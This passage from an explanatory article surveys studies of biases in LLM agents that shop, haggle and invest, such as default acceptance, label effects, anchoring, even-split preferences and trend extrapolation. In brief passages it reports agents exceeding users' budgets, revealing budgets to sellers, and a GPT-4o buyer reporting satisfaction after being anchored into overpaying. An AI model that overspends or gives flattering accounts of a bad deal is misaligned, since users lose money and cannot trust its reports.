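People accepted 35% of early suggestions, and eight of the models accepted significantly more. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting accepted 64% of early suggestions but only 13% of late ones. Cherep and colleagues treat such a gap as a fault, since the timing of a random suggestion doesn't change its value. Some drop is reasonable, though, because a player who has already looked for a good basket has less to gain from a random one. People's acceptance rate fell too, but much less.

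None of these responses is a framing, anchoring or relative-thinking effect. Looking first in the cheap row isn't clearly a presentation effect either, because the discount was real. The responses to defaults and suggestions are better evidence that the way options are presented can replace an agent's own search.

### The same score by different routes

Accepting the default was usually a good move. People averaged 161 points without a default and 175 with one, while nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179 with one. By those scores alone, the models would look about as good at the game as people.

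Without a default, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, worse than choosing at random, because it spent too much on uncovering cells. With a default, it accepted every time and scored similarly to people. That score isn't evidence of the model's skill, because it came from accepting defaults that a good rule had chosen. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the opposite problem of uncovering almost nothing, and a default hid that too.

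In a real shop, the seller chooses the default. If the cheapest adequate delivery option is already selected, an agent that always accepts defaults will look competent. If the shop starts preselecting a $12 warranty, the same agent will buy the warranty, and a developer who tested it only before the change would have had no warning. The random suggestions expose this weakness because an agent can't score well by accepting them blindly. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 matched people's scores in those rounds.

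The helpful start tested whether models could use good information. When the best cells were uncovered instead of random ones, people's average score rose from 163 points to 175, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whichever cells were uncovered, so its low scores were at least partly due to a lack of skill.

The strongest reasoning models mostly responded to the nudges about as much as people did, but this level of resistance was expensive. On its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. In the rounds with defaults, the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much to run as the minimal one, and the medium setting about 100 times as much. A company that runs millions of small purchases therefore has a reason to choose the minimal setting, and the user may never know which setting it chose.

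More reasoning doesn't protect agents against every nudge. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a shop through its graphical interface. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time. Preselecting it raised this to 92% for agents without reasoning and 86% for those with a high level of reasoning. A nudge based on what other people do multiplied the odds of choosing the target by about 39, compared with about 9 for preselection. Reasoning made the agents more susceptible to this nudge, perhaps because other people's choices, unlike a preselected box, are a reason to buy something.

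The cause of the sensitivity is unknown. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the prize game study, suggests that human feedback may teach models to go along with whatever the prompt seems to favour, but it didn't test this. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep says that people often confuse nudges with attacks. Developers may be able to detect and remove an attack, but they can't remove every nudge, because every shop has to list some product first.

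### When the agent doesn't look

An agent can also overpay because it never finds out what it needs to know. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model has to request each fact about a product separately. Eight models chose between coffee products, with instructions that either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or were vaguer. In some sessions each request carried a simulated cost of $10. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports how often the models chose the lowest unit price:

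| Instruction | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

With the vague instruction and the $10 cost, the models often didn't request the package's weight or the cents in its price. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price undivided. The models still sometimes didn't request the weight, which is needed to calculate a unit price.

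Much of the fall from 89% to 29% could be good sense rather than a failure. Suppose that checking the weights has a 50% chance of revealing a bag that saves the user $3. The check is then worth $1.50 on average, so nobody should pay $10 for it. If the cost is real to the user, the 83% is the questionable figure, since those agents paid far more to find the best unit price than they were likely to save. If the user wanted the lowest unit price at any cost, the agents were right to look. Tool-Lab therefore shows mainly that the precision of the instruction determines how hard an agent looks. The vague and specific instructions also set different tasks, so the difference in results between them is not a framing effect.

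The experiment resembles the jacket problem, since the chooser has to weigh a saving against what it takes to get it. But Tool-Lab varied the cost of looking and not the size of the bill, so it can't show relative thinking. A test of relative thinking would offer the same likely saving on a $15 bag of coffee and a $900 coffee machine. Looking would have to take time rather than money, because a relative thinker would give less weight to both the saving and a dollar cost on the expensive item, and might make the same choice for both items.

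Agents sometimes stop searching early even when looking further is free. *MemoryArena* (2026), a test of agents' memory over several sessions, includes a log in which GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturiser and bought the first plausible result for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at more options and found a suitable one for $13.45. GPT-5-mini overpaid even though no label or preselected option steered it. A single log doesn't show how often this happens.

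### Is it a mistake to follow a badge?

When a user has stated no preference, following a badge or a rating may be the best an agent can do, and doing so can produce large effects in ABxLab. Suppose two pans look identical to the agent, and the better of two such pans has the badge 55% of the time. The badge is barely informative, but an agent with no other information should still choose the pan with the badge every time. ABxLab would record this as an effect of 100 points. The 53-point effect for GPT-5 with equal ratings and prices is therefore not evidence that the model gives labels too much weight.

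The results with user profiles also support the objection. When the user distrusted experts, the agents mostly stopped following the labels, as they should if they use labels to fill gaps in what they know about the user. Agents that followed labels blindly would have continued.

The objection doesn't justify the effects of viewing order, since the researchers randomised which product came first and the order of two browser tabs isn't evidence of quality. Its strength also depends on who wrote the badge. A marketplace that counts sales has some basis for calling a product a best seller, but a seller can type the same words into a description. An agent with access to the web could check whether Wirecutter recommends the pan. It shouldn't give an unchecked claim the same weight as a checked one, particularly once sellers start writing for agents.

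An agent can also ask what the user wants. Visa tested how well 22 agents do this by sending them to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance for a simulated shopper, who volunteered only some of the requirements. For example, the TV might have to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. According to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, which used Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, reached 82%. The agents failed because they lacked skill at finding out what the shopper needed, not because of any of the three biases. But an agent that fails to ask has to guess, which makes it more likely to rely on whatever badge the page shows.

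### From percentage points to dollars

A better test of whether an agent gives a label too much weight is how much it will pay for one. The expected cost of a label to the user is

(increase in the chance of buying the labelled product) × (extra price − extra value to the user).

In this example, the $38 and $55 frying pans are equally good for the user, so buying the $55 pan wastes $17. The shop adds a best-seller label to the $55 pan. The price gap is 45% of the lower price, which is within the range of ABxLab's original pairs, so the average label effects from those pairs give a rough estimate of the label's effect here. Those effects have to be halved to compare a labelled pan with an unlabelled one.

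| Chooser | Label effect in ABxLab | Increase in the chance of buying the $55 pan | Expected loss per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 points | 18.6 points | $3.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 points | 15.0 points | $2.55 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 points | 6.7 points | $1.14 |
| People | 9.9 points | about 5 points | $0.84 |
| o3 | 7.7 points | about 4 points | $0.65 |

Over 100 such purchases, the label would cost a user of Claude Sonnet 4 about $316 and a user of o3 about $65. If the better handle on the $55 pan were worth $10 to the user, only $7 of the $17 extra price would be wasted, and the loss with Claude Sonnet 4 would fall to $1.30 per purchase. If the handle were worth more than $17, the user would benefit from the label.

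Product order can cost the user much more. For GPT-4.1 Nano, showing the $55 pan first instead of second would raise the chance that the model buys it by 88.8 percentage points, at an expected cost of $15.10. But a large effect on choices does not always cost the user much. The 62-point label effect for GPT-4o comes from pairs with equal prices, so it would cost the user nothing if the two products were equally good.

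These estimates assume that a label has the same effect on every pair, but it probably matters less when the labelled product costs much more. Economists handle this by estimating willingness to pay from many choices at different prices. In the usual model, with two products that differ only in price and a badge,

P(choosing the product with the badge) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−[b − a × extra price]))

where a is the weight on each dollar and b is the weight on the badge. The agent is indifferent when the two terms in the square brackets cancel out, so the badge is worth b ÷ a dollars to it. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.6, the badge is worth $12. The agent would buy the product with the badge 65% of the time at equal prices, 50% of the time if it cost $12 more, and 44% of the time if it cost $17 more.

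Reusens and colleagues mention a study that used this kind of method to estimate what language models will pay for features of a hotel room. Studies that use it should vary the order of the options, because order affected the choices of most models in ABxLab when ratings and prices were equal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies the same idea to sellers' influence on AI shoppers by setting a cue against a price difference in the same choice.

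The method could also provide the missing test of relative thinking in shopping. The test could compare how much extra an agent would pay for delivery two days sooner on a $55 pan and on a $900 phone. If it would pay $6 on the pan and $40 on the phone, and the user needed both equally soon, the size of the bill would be the most likely explanation. Free delivery would work less well as the benefit because it saves the user roughly the same amount of money on either item. An agent with a fixed value for money should accept the same extra price for it on both. A relative thinker might do the same if it treats both the saving and the extra price as money, because both would seem smaller next to the larger bill.

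## Agents that negotiate

In a shop with fixed prices, an agent chooses only which product to buy. When the price is negotiable, the agent also decides what to offer and when to stop negotiating, and either decision can cost the user money.

A buyer's reservation price is the most she would pay, and a seller's is the least he would accept. If hers is higher, any price between the two makes both of them better off than no deal. Negotiators call this gap the bargaining range. Suppose a woman would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and its owner would accept as little as $60. At a price of p dollars, she gains 100 − p and he gains p − 60. The two gains add up to $40, so haggling within the range only changes how they split the $40.

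Neither side knows the other's limit, which is why opening offers matter. Suppose the woman's agent opens at $50, and both sides then make equal concessions until they meet halfway between their openings:

| Seller opens at | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $70 | $30 | $10 |
| $110 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $130 | $90 | $10 | $30 |

Each extra dollar in the seller's opening offer adds 50 cents to the price (an anchoring index of 0.5), and each dollar added to the price reduces the woman's gain by a dollar. From the first row to the last, the price rises by only 29%, but her gain falls by two-thirds.

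Buyers can use the same tactic. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), average prices were lower when the buyer's agent made the first offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a transcript in which a trained buyer with a $56 budget opened very low and paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24.

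### How far a high opening moves the price

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had seller agents try to anchor buyer agents. They took 161 items from a dataset of online haggling, with a target price for each side. Two copies of the same model negotiated over each item twice, with randomly assigned personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition. In the baseline, neither agent got instructions about anchoring. In the second condition, the seller was told to open above its target price, by an amount of its choosing. In the third, the buyer was also told about the tactic.

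The study measures the result for the buyer as

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

and defines susceptibility to anchoring as the utility in the baseline minus the utility when the seller opens high. The agents never saw the maximum. The researchers set it for scoring only, at 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. This makes it possible to convert the utilities into a simpler figure, the position of the average price between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's (100%):

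| Model | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

All differences between conditions are statistically significant. The tactic moved the price by 26 to 44% of the distance between the two targets, and a warning reversed only part of this shift.

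The opening price may not fully explain the higher final price, though. In one negotiation over an apartment, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and settled for $2,150. When told to anchor, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300 when the opening price rose by only $200, which is more than anchoring on the number would normally produce. The difference could be chance, but the instruction may also have made the seller concede less in later rounds.

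To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers kept the seller fixed and changed the buyer. The high opening raised the price for QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, by 18 points on the scale above, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. When QwQ had a warning, the high opening did not raise its price. Without a warning, o1's price rose by 28 points, about as much as GPT-4o's. With one, it rose by 14 points, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. Personality had no detectable effect on susceptibility, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 for all five traits tested.

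After each deal, both agents answered a 16-question survey about their satisfaction. In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers read closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported being more satisfied after the seller had anchored it, despite paying more, apparently because it had talked the seller down from a higher number. A user who asks such an agent how the negotiation went could get a favorable report of a bad deal.

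### When following an opening offer is sensible

An owner who asks $130 for a bicycle probably has a higher limit than one who asks $90, so a buyer can learn something about the owner's limit from the asking price. The buyers in the Kyoto experiment who got no warning may have been doing this. The results from the buyers who were warned are better evidence of bias, because those buyers knew the opening price was inflated. But they didn't know by how much, so they still had some reason to respond to it.

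A cleaner test would control what the opening reveals. Suppose the agent knows that the bicycle is worth $100 to its user and that the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80. It sees an opening price of $90 or $120, then makes one final offer of b dollars, which the seller accepts if it meets his limit. If the opening is random, the expected gain is

(100 − b) × (b − 40) ÷ 40

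which is highest at b = 70, whatever the opening was. In a second version, the agent learns that the opening is always 1.5 times the seller's limit, so it can calculate the limit and offer exactly that.

| How the opening arises | Best offer after $90 | Best offer after $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | $70 | $70 |
| 1.5 times the seller's limit | $60 | $80 |

In the random version, an agent is anchored if it offers more after the $120 opening. The opening is useful information in the other version, so an agent that makes the same offer after both openings is ignoring it. The agent is limited to one final offer because in longer negotiations a seller's later offers usually start from his opening, so even an unbiased buyer may pay more after a high one.

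Anchoring can also cost less than the difference in price suggests. In the random version of the test, offering $80 instead of $70 lowers the expected gain only from $22.50 to $20, because the higher offer always succeeds and the lower one fails a quarter of the time.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) comes close to this design, with 13 models bargaining against a simulated counterpart whose limits the researchers know. Some agents had to infer the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, some received the correct probabilities, and some received the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct probabilities closed 1% of the gap between its results and those of a calculated best strategy, while the true values closed all of it. Either it already inferred well or it made little use of the probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with the true values, which suggests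 that it lacks bargaining skill. Because the counterpart's opening offers are random, researchers could test for anchoring by comparing how agents that know its limit respond to high and low openings.

### A taste for even splits

An agent can also lose money by being fair. If the owner of the bicycle would have settled for $65, an agent that proposes $80 because it divides the gains equally has given away $15 of its user's money. Economists often describe such preferences with a formula from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

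value = own gain − envy × (the other side's lead) − guilt × (own lead)

where a lead is how much more one side gains than the other, and counts as zero for the side that is behind. Take an agent with a guilt weight of 0.6. Buying at $65 gives the woman $35 and the seller $5, which the agent values at 35 − 0.6 × 30 = 17. Buying at $80 gives each side $20, which it values at 20, so it prefers to pay more. Any guilt weight above 0.5 has this effect, because each dollar handed over shrinks the lead by two.

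*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) estimated both weights for an earlier generation of models using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Of nine models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, six understood the game well enough to be analysed. These generally had higher guilt weights and lower envy weights than people, so they made generous offers and accepted offers that many people would reject. Accepting a poor offer is sensible if only the money matters and the players never meet again. A generous offer is harder to interpret, since it may be a precaution against refusal.

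*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), removes that motive. In its version of the dictator game, the proposer keeps the whole pot if the offer is refused, so a proposer who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the ten open-weight models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The other eight had estimated guilt weights from about 1.5 to 3.7, compared with a cited human average below 0.5.

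These weights probably overstate the models' preference for fairness. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40% was that such offers "are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game but not in this one, so the reasoning may have come from the ultimatum game, which is more famous.

The model's role mattered too. These are the estimated offers when the prompt asked for no explanation:

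| Model | Advises the proposer | Takes the role of "Player A" | Plays as "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Three of these models were generous when they played the game themselves but almost selfish when they advised a player. An agent that bargains for a user shares features of both roles, because it makes the offers itself but with someone else's money. No model in the game made offers on someone else's behalf, so the results don't show whether such an agent would behave more like a player or an adviser.

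When Cook and colleagues described the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero. People also apply different standards to sharing a windfall and to trading, so this shift isn't necessarily an error. Buying a bicycle is more like trading currency than sharing a windfall, so the dictator game may overstate how much an agent would give away in a real purchase.

An agent that haggles usually doesn't know the limits of the bargaining range, so it can't divide that range equally and can only split the gap between the offers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, a buyer's agent advertised for a bike and announced that it had up to $100. A seller's agent suggested $75 for a worn folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and the buyer's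 agent had still offered $55, the same rule would have produced a price of $75. Splitting the difference favors the side with the more extreme opening offer, so an agent's preference for a split that looks fair can strengthen the effect of an anchor.

### What a fair offer can buy

Fair offers can also make money for the principal. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer and its owner is sure to accept $80. The buyer would gain $20 at that price and $35 at $65, so offering $65 is better only if the owner would accept it more than about 57% of the time. A buyer who wants the owner's help with repairs next year has a further reason to offer a fair price.

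*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models as sellers in a simulated consumer market. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin but closed so few deals that its total profit was well below that of GPT-4.1, which accepted thinner margins.

But an agent can close nearly every possible deal and still claim a large share. In *TERMS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% of the possible deals and kept an average of 70% of the bargaining range in those it closed, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% and kept 52%. All 13 models kept less when the simulated counterpart's messages revealed its attitude than when they were neutral. Warm messages led the models to concede too much, even though the messages never affected the prices the counterpart would accept. The benchmark can't reward fairness, however, because the counterpart never walks away from an offer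 within its limits and never does business with the agent again.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between agents. It found that dominant agents claimed more value in the agreements they reached, but found no significant effect of dominance on other outcomes.

The principal should decide how much to pay for goodwill. One participant in *Project Deal* asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because the other traders were his coworkers. An even split was probably worth the money to him. A user buying from a stranger may want the agent to haggle, and an agent that splits evenly by default would not serve that user.

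### When both sides use agents

An agent can also lose money by never comparing offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants and contractors. Across the models, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, the least affected, chose the first contractor proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

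An agent that accepts the first adequate offer has stopped searching. The paper calls this anchoring, though the agent hasn't misjudged a price. Stopping is sensible if waiting would hurt the user, but it costs the user money if a better offer is about to arrive. The habit also rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of charging less. It may help explain why longer lists of search results made customers worse off. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

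Zhu and colleagues measured what happens when one side has a weaker model. Their agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, replacing one side with an older or smaller model had these effects:

| Weaker model | As buyer, pays | As seller, receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% more | 8% less |
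| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1% more | 7% less |

Buyers had less to lose, because even DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of only 6.1% from a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 got 3.0%, about half as much. The average payment was $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the percentages in the table.

The same agents sometimes exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Stronger models overspent less often, o3 in 2.7% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. Overspending is a failure to follow an instruction rather than a bias, and payment software can prevent it by refusing any payment over the budget.

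A spending limit doesn't stop a buyer agent from overpaying within a generous budget. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, some buyers paid more than retail. In the transcripts, sellers ask for the budget early on, buyers reveal it, and sellers then base their offers on it. Zhu and colleagues also found that discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest, and suggest that agents bargain less when they have more to spend. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is far below the retail price can afford a deal only with a large discount. Comparing a budget equal to the retail price with one 20% above it would be a fairer test, since both buyers could afford any offer at or below retail.

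Newer models are better at avoiding outright losses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 buyer-supplier negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Models in the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. The split of the gains depended strongly on the developer. When each model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. A general preference for even splits would not produce such different shares.

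*Project Deal* tested how stronger and weaker agents fared when trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them in four parallel markets, and only the deals from one market were carried out. In two of the markets, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave that instruction.

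The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

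## Agents that invest

An agent that invests has to forecast as well as choose, because the value of a share, unlike that of most products, depends on what happens after the purchase. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of people who use generative AI, in which 35% said they used a language model to make the final decision on whether to buy or sell a stock.

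Suppose a woman gives her agent $10,000 to invest. If the agent buys a fund because it expects last month's rise to continue, and the data don't support that forecast, it has made a belief error. If it forecasts the same results for two funds but prefers the one with the more dramatic price chart, it has made a preference error. In the formula for expected utility, a belief error is a wrong probability p, and a preference error makes the value u depend on something other than the outcome.

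A model can get better at judging what is likely while getting worse at judging how much a loss should matter, as the larger and newer models did in the classic questions from Bini and colleagues. In investing, one reason may be that later events show which forecasts were right, but not how much a particular investor should mind a loss. Bini and colleagues report the same split in two experiments closer to real investing.

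### Forecasting a random series

The first experiment repeats one that Afrouzi and colleagues published in 2023 with human participants. Each series follows the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + noise

where ρ is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 the last value says nothing about the next one, and at ρ = 1 the best forecast is the last value plus μ. Bini and colleagues set μ to 0 and simulated 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. A model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all. From the forecasts, the researchers calculated the persistence that the model seemed to perceive.

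In forecasts one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated persistence close to its true level. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated it, especially when it was low, and people make the same mistake.

To see what this does to a forecast, take an invented fund that returns 1% a month on average and returned 6% last month. Its true persistence is 0.2, but the agent perceives 0.6. The forecast is the average plus the part of last month's extra 5 points that should remain:

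| Months ahead | Correct forecast | Agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.0% | 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0% |
| 2 | 1 + 0.2² × 5 = 1.2% | 1 + 0.6² × 5 = 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 + 0.2⁵ × 5 = 1.0% | 1 + 0.6⁵ × 5 = 1.4% |

The agent expects to earn $400 next month on $10,000, when it should expect $200. If another fund offered a reliable 3%, the agent would wrongly pass it up. After a bad month, the agent expects too little and sells too readily.

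The three large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. The effect in money is much smaller than their perceived persistence suggests, because calculating that figure involves taking a fifth root. A model that carries only 10% of the latest surprise into its five-step forecast has a perceived persistence of 0.63, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. In the example, a perceived persistence of 0.63 instead of 0.2 would raise the forecast only from 1.0% to 1.5%.

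### Investing from a price chart

The second experiment repeats a 2022 study by Bose, Cordes and colleagues. Each model saw charts of 1,000 randomly chosen American stocks, based on their daily returns in 2017, and saw each chart four times. Each time, it decided how much of 1,000 units of money to put in the stock for the next 12 months, and the rest went into a safe account.

The main measure is visual salience, an average of the stock's daily returns that gives more weight to days that stand out on the chart. It is high when the most noticeable moves are rises. People invest more in such stocks, even after the researchers account for several other explanations. The table, calculated from estimates by Bini and colleagues, shows how many percentage points the share of money invested changes for each one-unit rise in visual salience.

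| Family | Smaller model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Claude | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemini | −3.0 | −0.8 |

The figure is higher for the large model in every family, although the difference is not statistically significant for GPT. Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models are more human-like in this respect. But only Claude 3 Opus put more money into visually striking stocks. GPT-4's figure was close to zero, as expected of an investor who ignores how a chart looks. Bini and colleagues regard the smaller models' negative figures as rational, because a stock whose chart attracts other investors is probably overpriced. On that reading, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less rational than the smaller models in their families, but they still did not favor visually striking stocks as people do.

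The effect also may not come from preferences. A striking rise may have made Claude expect higher returns rather than changed its preferences. The models gave no forecasts in this task, and asking for one before each investment would help separate the two explanations.

### Expecting recent returns to continue

Extrapolation means expecting a recent trend to continue, and it is a bias when the expectation is stronger than the data support. Chen, Green and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,283 weekly contests from a website where people had ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the following week. The model saw 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without company names.

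In these data, returns tended to reverse slightly from one week to the next, but GPT-4o ranked recent winners higher. It gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for people. The part of its ranking based on past returns was negatively related to the next week's returns, so following the model's rankings would have been a poor strategy. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is more biased than people, because they had news and other information that the model lacked.

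The clearest evidence comes from simulated histories of the whole stock market. The researchers generated 12 monthly returns with a known persistence and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. The latest return should count heavily when persistence is 0.9, not at all when it is 0, and slightly in the opposite direction when it is −0.9. GPT-4o barely adjusted for persistence, giving the latest return weights of 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 respectively.

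Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o1-preview extrapolated from real market returns in much the same way, so size alone doesn't explain why the large models tested by Bini and colleagues did so well at short forecasts. The tasks also differed, because Bini and colleagues showed their models 40 values and told them that the values came from a stable random process. The market question copied an investor survey that begins "Do you feel", which may lead models to express a mood more than to calculate.

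General instructions to avoid human biases hardly helped. GPT-4o improved most when told that investors tend to expect trends to continue and asked to consider whether the current one might reverse. It then gave the latest month about a third less weight.

GPT-4o judged risk better than the chief financial officers in an earlier survey. Chen, Green and colleagues asked it for ranges that should contain a stock's return the next month 80% of the time, and its ranges did so 69% of the time. The financial officers, who gave such ranges for the whole market, were right only 36% of the time. However, the range of the stock's past returns would have contained the return 78% of the time, so an agent's developer has little reason to ask the model.

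One of GPT-4o's errors was not human-like. Its forecasts were higher when it was shown a chart of returns than when it was shown a chart of prices, while people's forecasts in an earlier study were lower. A developer who checked only for the human pattern could miss an opposite bias.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. Taxes aside, the price an investor paid for a share should not affect whether she keeps it. Prospect theory offers an explanation if investors measure gains and losses from that price.

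Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the effect in a simulated market with 14 models from 2024 and 2025. Most markets had 20 agents running on the same model, and others mixed two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% per period. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal odds, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Its fundamental value was therefore constant:

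average dividend ÷ interest rate = 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

Agents were 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid. After Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agents' own price forecasts, the difference fell to 1.6 to 3.3 points. They conclude that the purchase price affects the agents independently of their beliefs.

That conclusion is doubtful because of how Ouyang and Sui defined a gain. The agents paid nothing for their first four shares, so the researchers set the purchase price of those shares at 14. For an agent that had bought no others, a "gain" meant that the price was above 14, in which case selling was right. At a price of 16, the cash from a sale earns 0.80 per period, while the share pays 0.70 on average and is worth only 14 at the end. The problem remains after accounting for forecasts, because an agent that expects the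 price to stay at 16 for a while should still sell before the end.

A cleaner test would give two agents the same share, which is worth 14 but priced at 13. One agent would have paid 11 for it and the other 15. Both should keep it, so if the agent that paid 11 were more likely to sell, that would be a disposition effect.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a simpler design in which a model must sell one of two assets it owns, one that has risen and one that has fallen. The test then swaps which asset rose and which fell, so a liking for one asset can't explain the answers. But a model would also sell the winner both times if it believed that recent gains would reverse.

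After a price rise, extrapolation makes an agent more likely to hold an asset, while the disposition effect makes it more likely to sell. An agent with both biases could trade about as often as an unbiased one, so developers need to measure its forecasts as well as its trades.

### Markets made up of models

When people trade in markets like this one, prices often climb far above the fundamental value and then crash. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 human markets with markets of 20 identical agents, using almost the same rules over 30 periods. With most of the models, prices stayed much closer to the fundamental value of 14 than they did in the human markets. But Ouyang and Sui found large bubbles with some models. The table converts both studies' results into the typical distance between the price and 14.

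| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | under 0.1 |

Even the worst models mispriced the share by about half as much as people did. Henning and colleagues conclude that models are a poor substitute for human traders in research, and their results are good evidence that models don't have a general human-like tendency to form bubbles. Some of the models' mispricing also looked unlike that of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value of 14 before the price recovered, which none of the human markets did to that extent.

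The two studies got very different results for the same models, though. GPT-4o's typical error was six times as large in the second study, even though that study's prompt specified that a share was worth exactly 14. Differences in wording, number of periods and model version could all have contributed. Ouyang and Sui also found that instructions to chase trends made bubbles larger, while instructions to focus on fundamentals made them smaller. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will trade under another.

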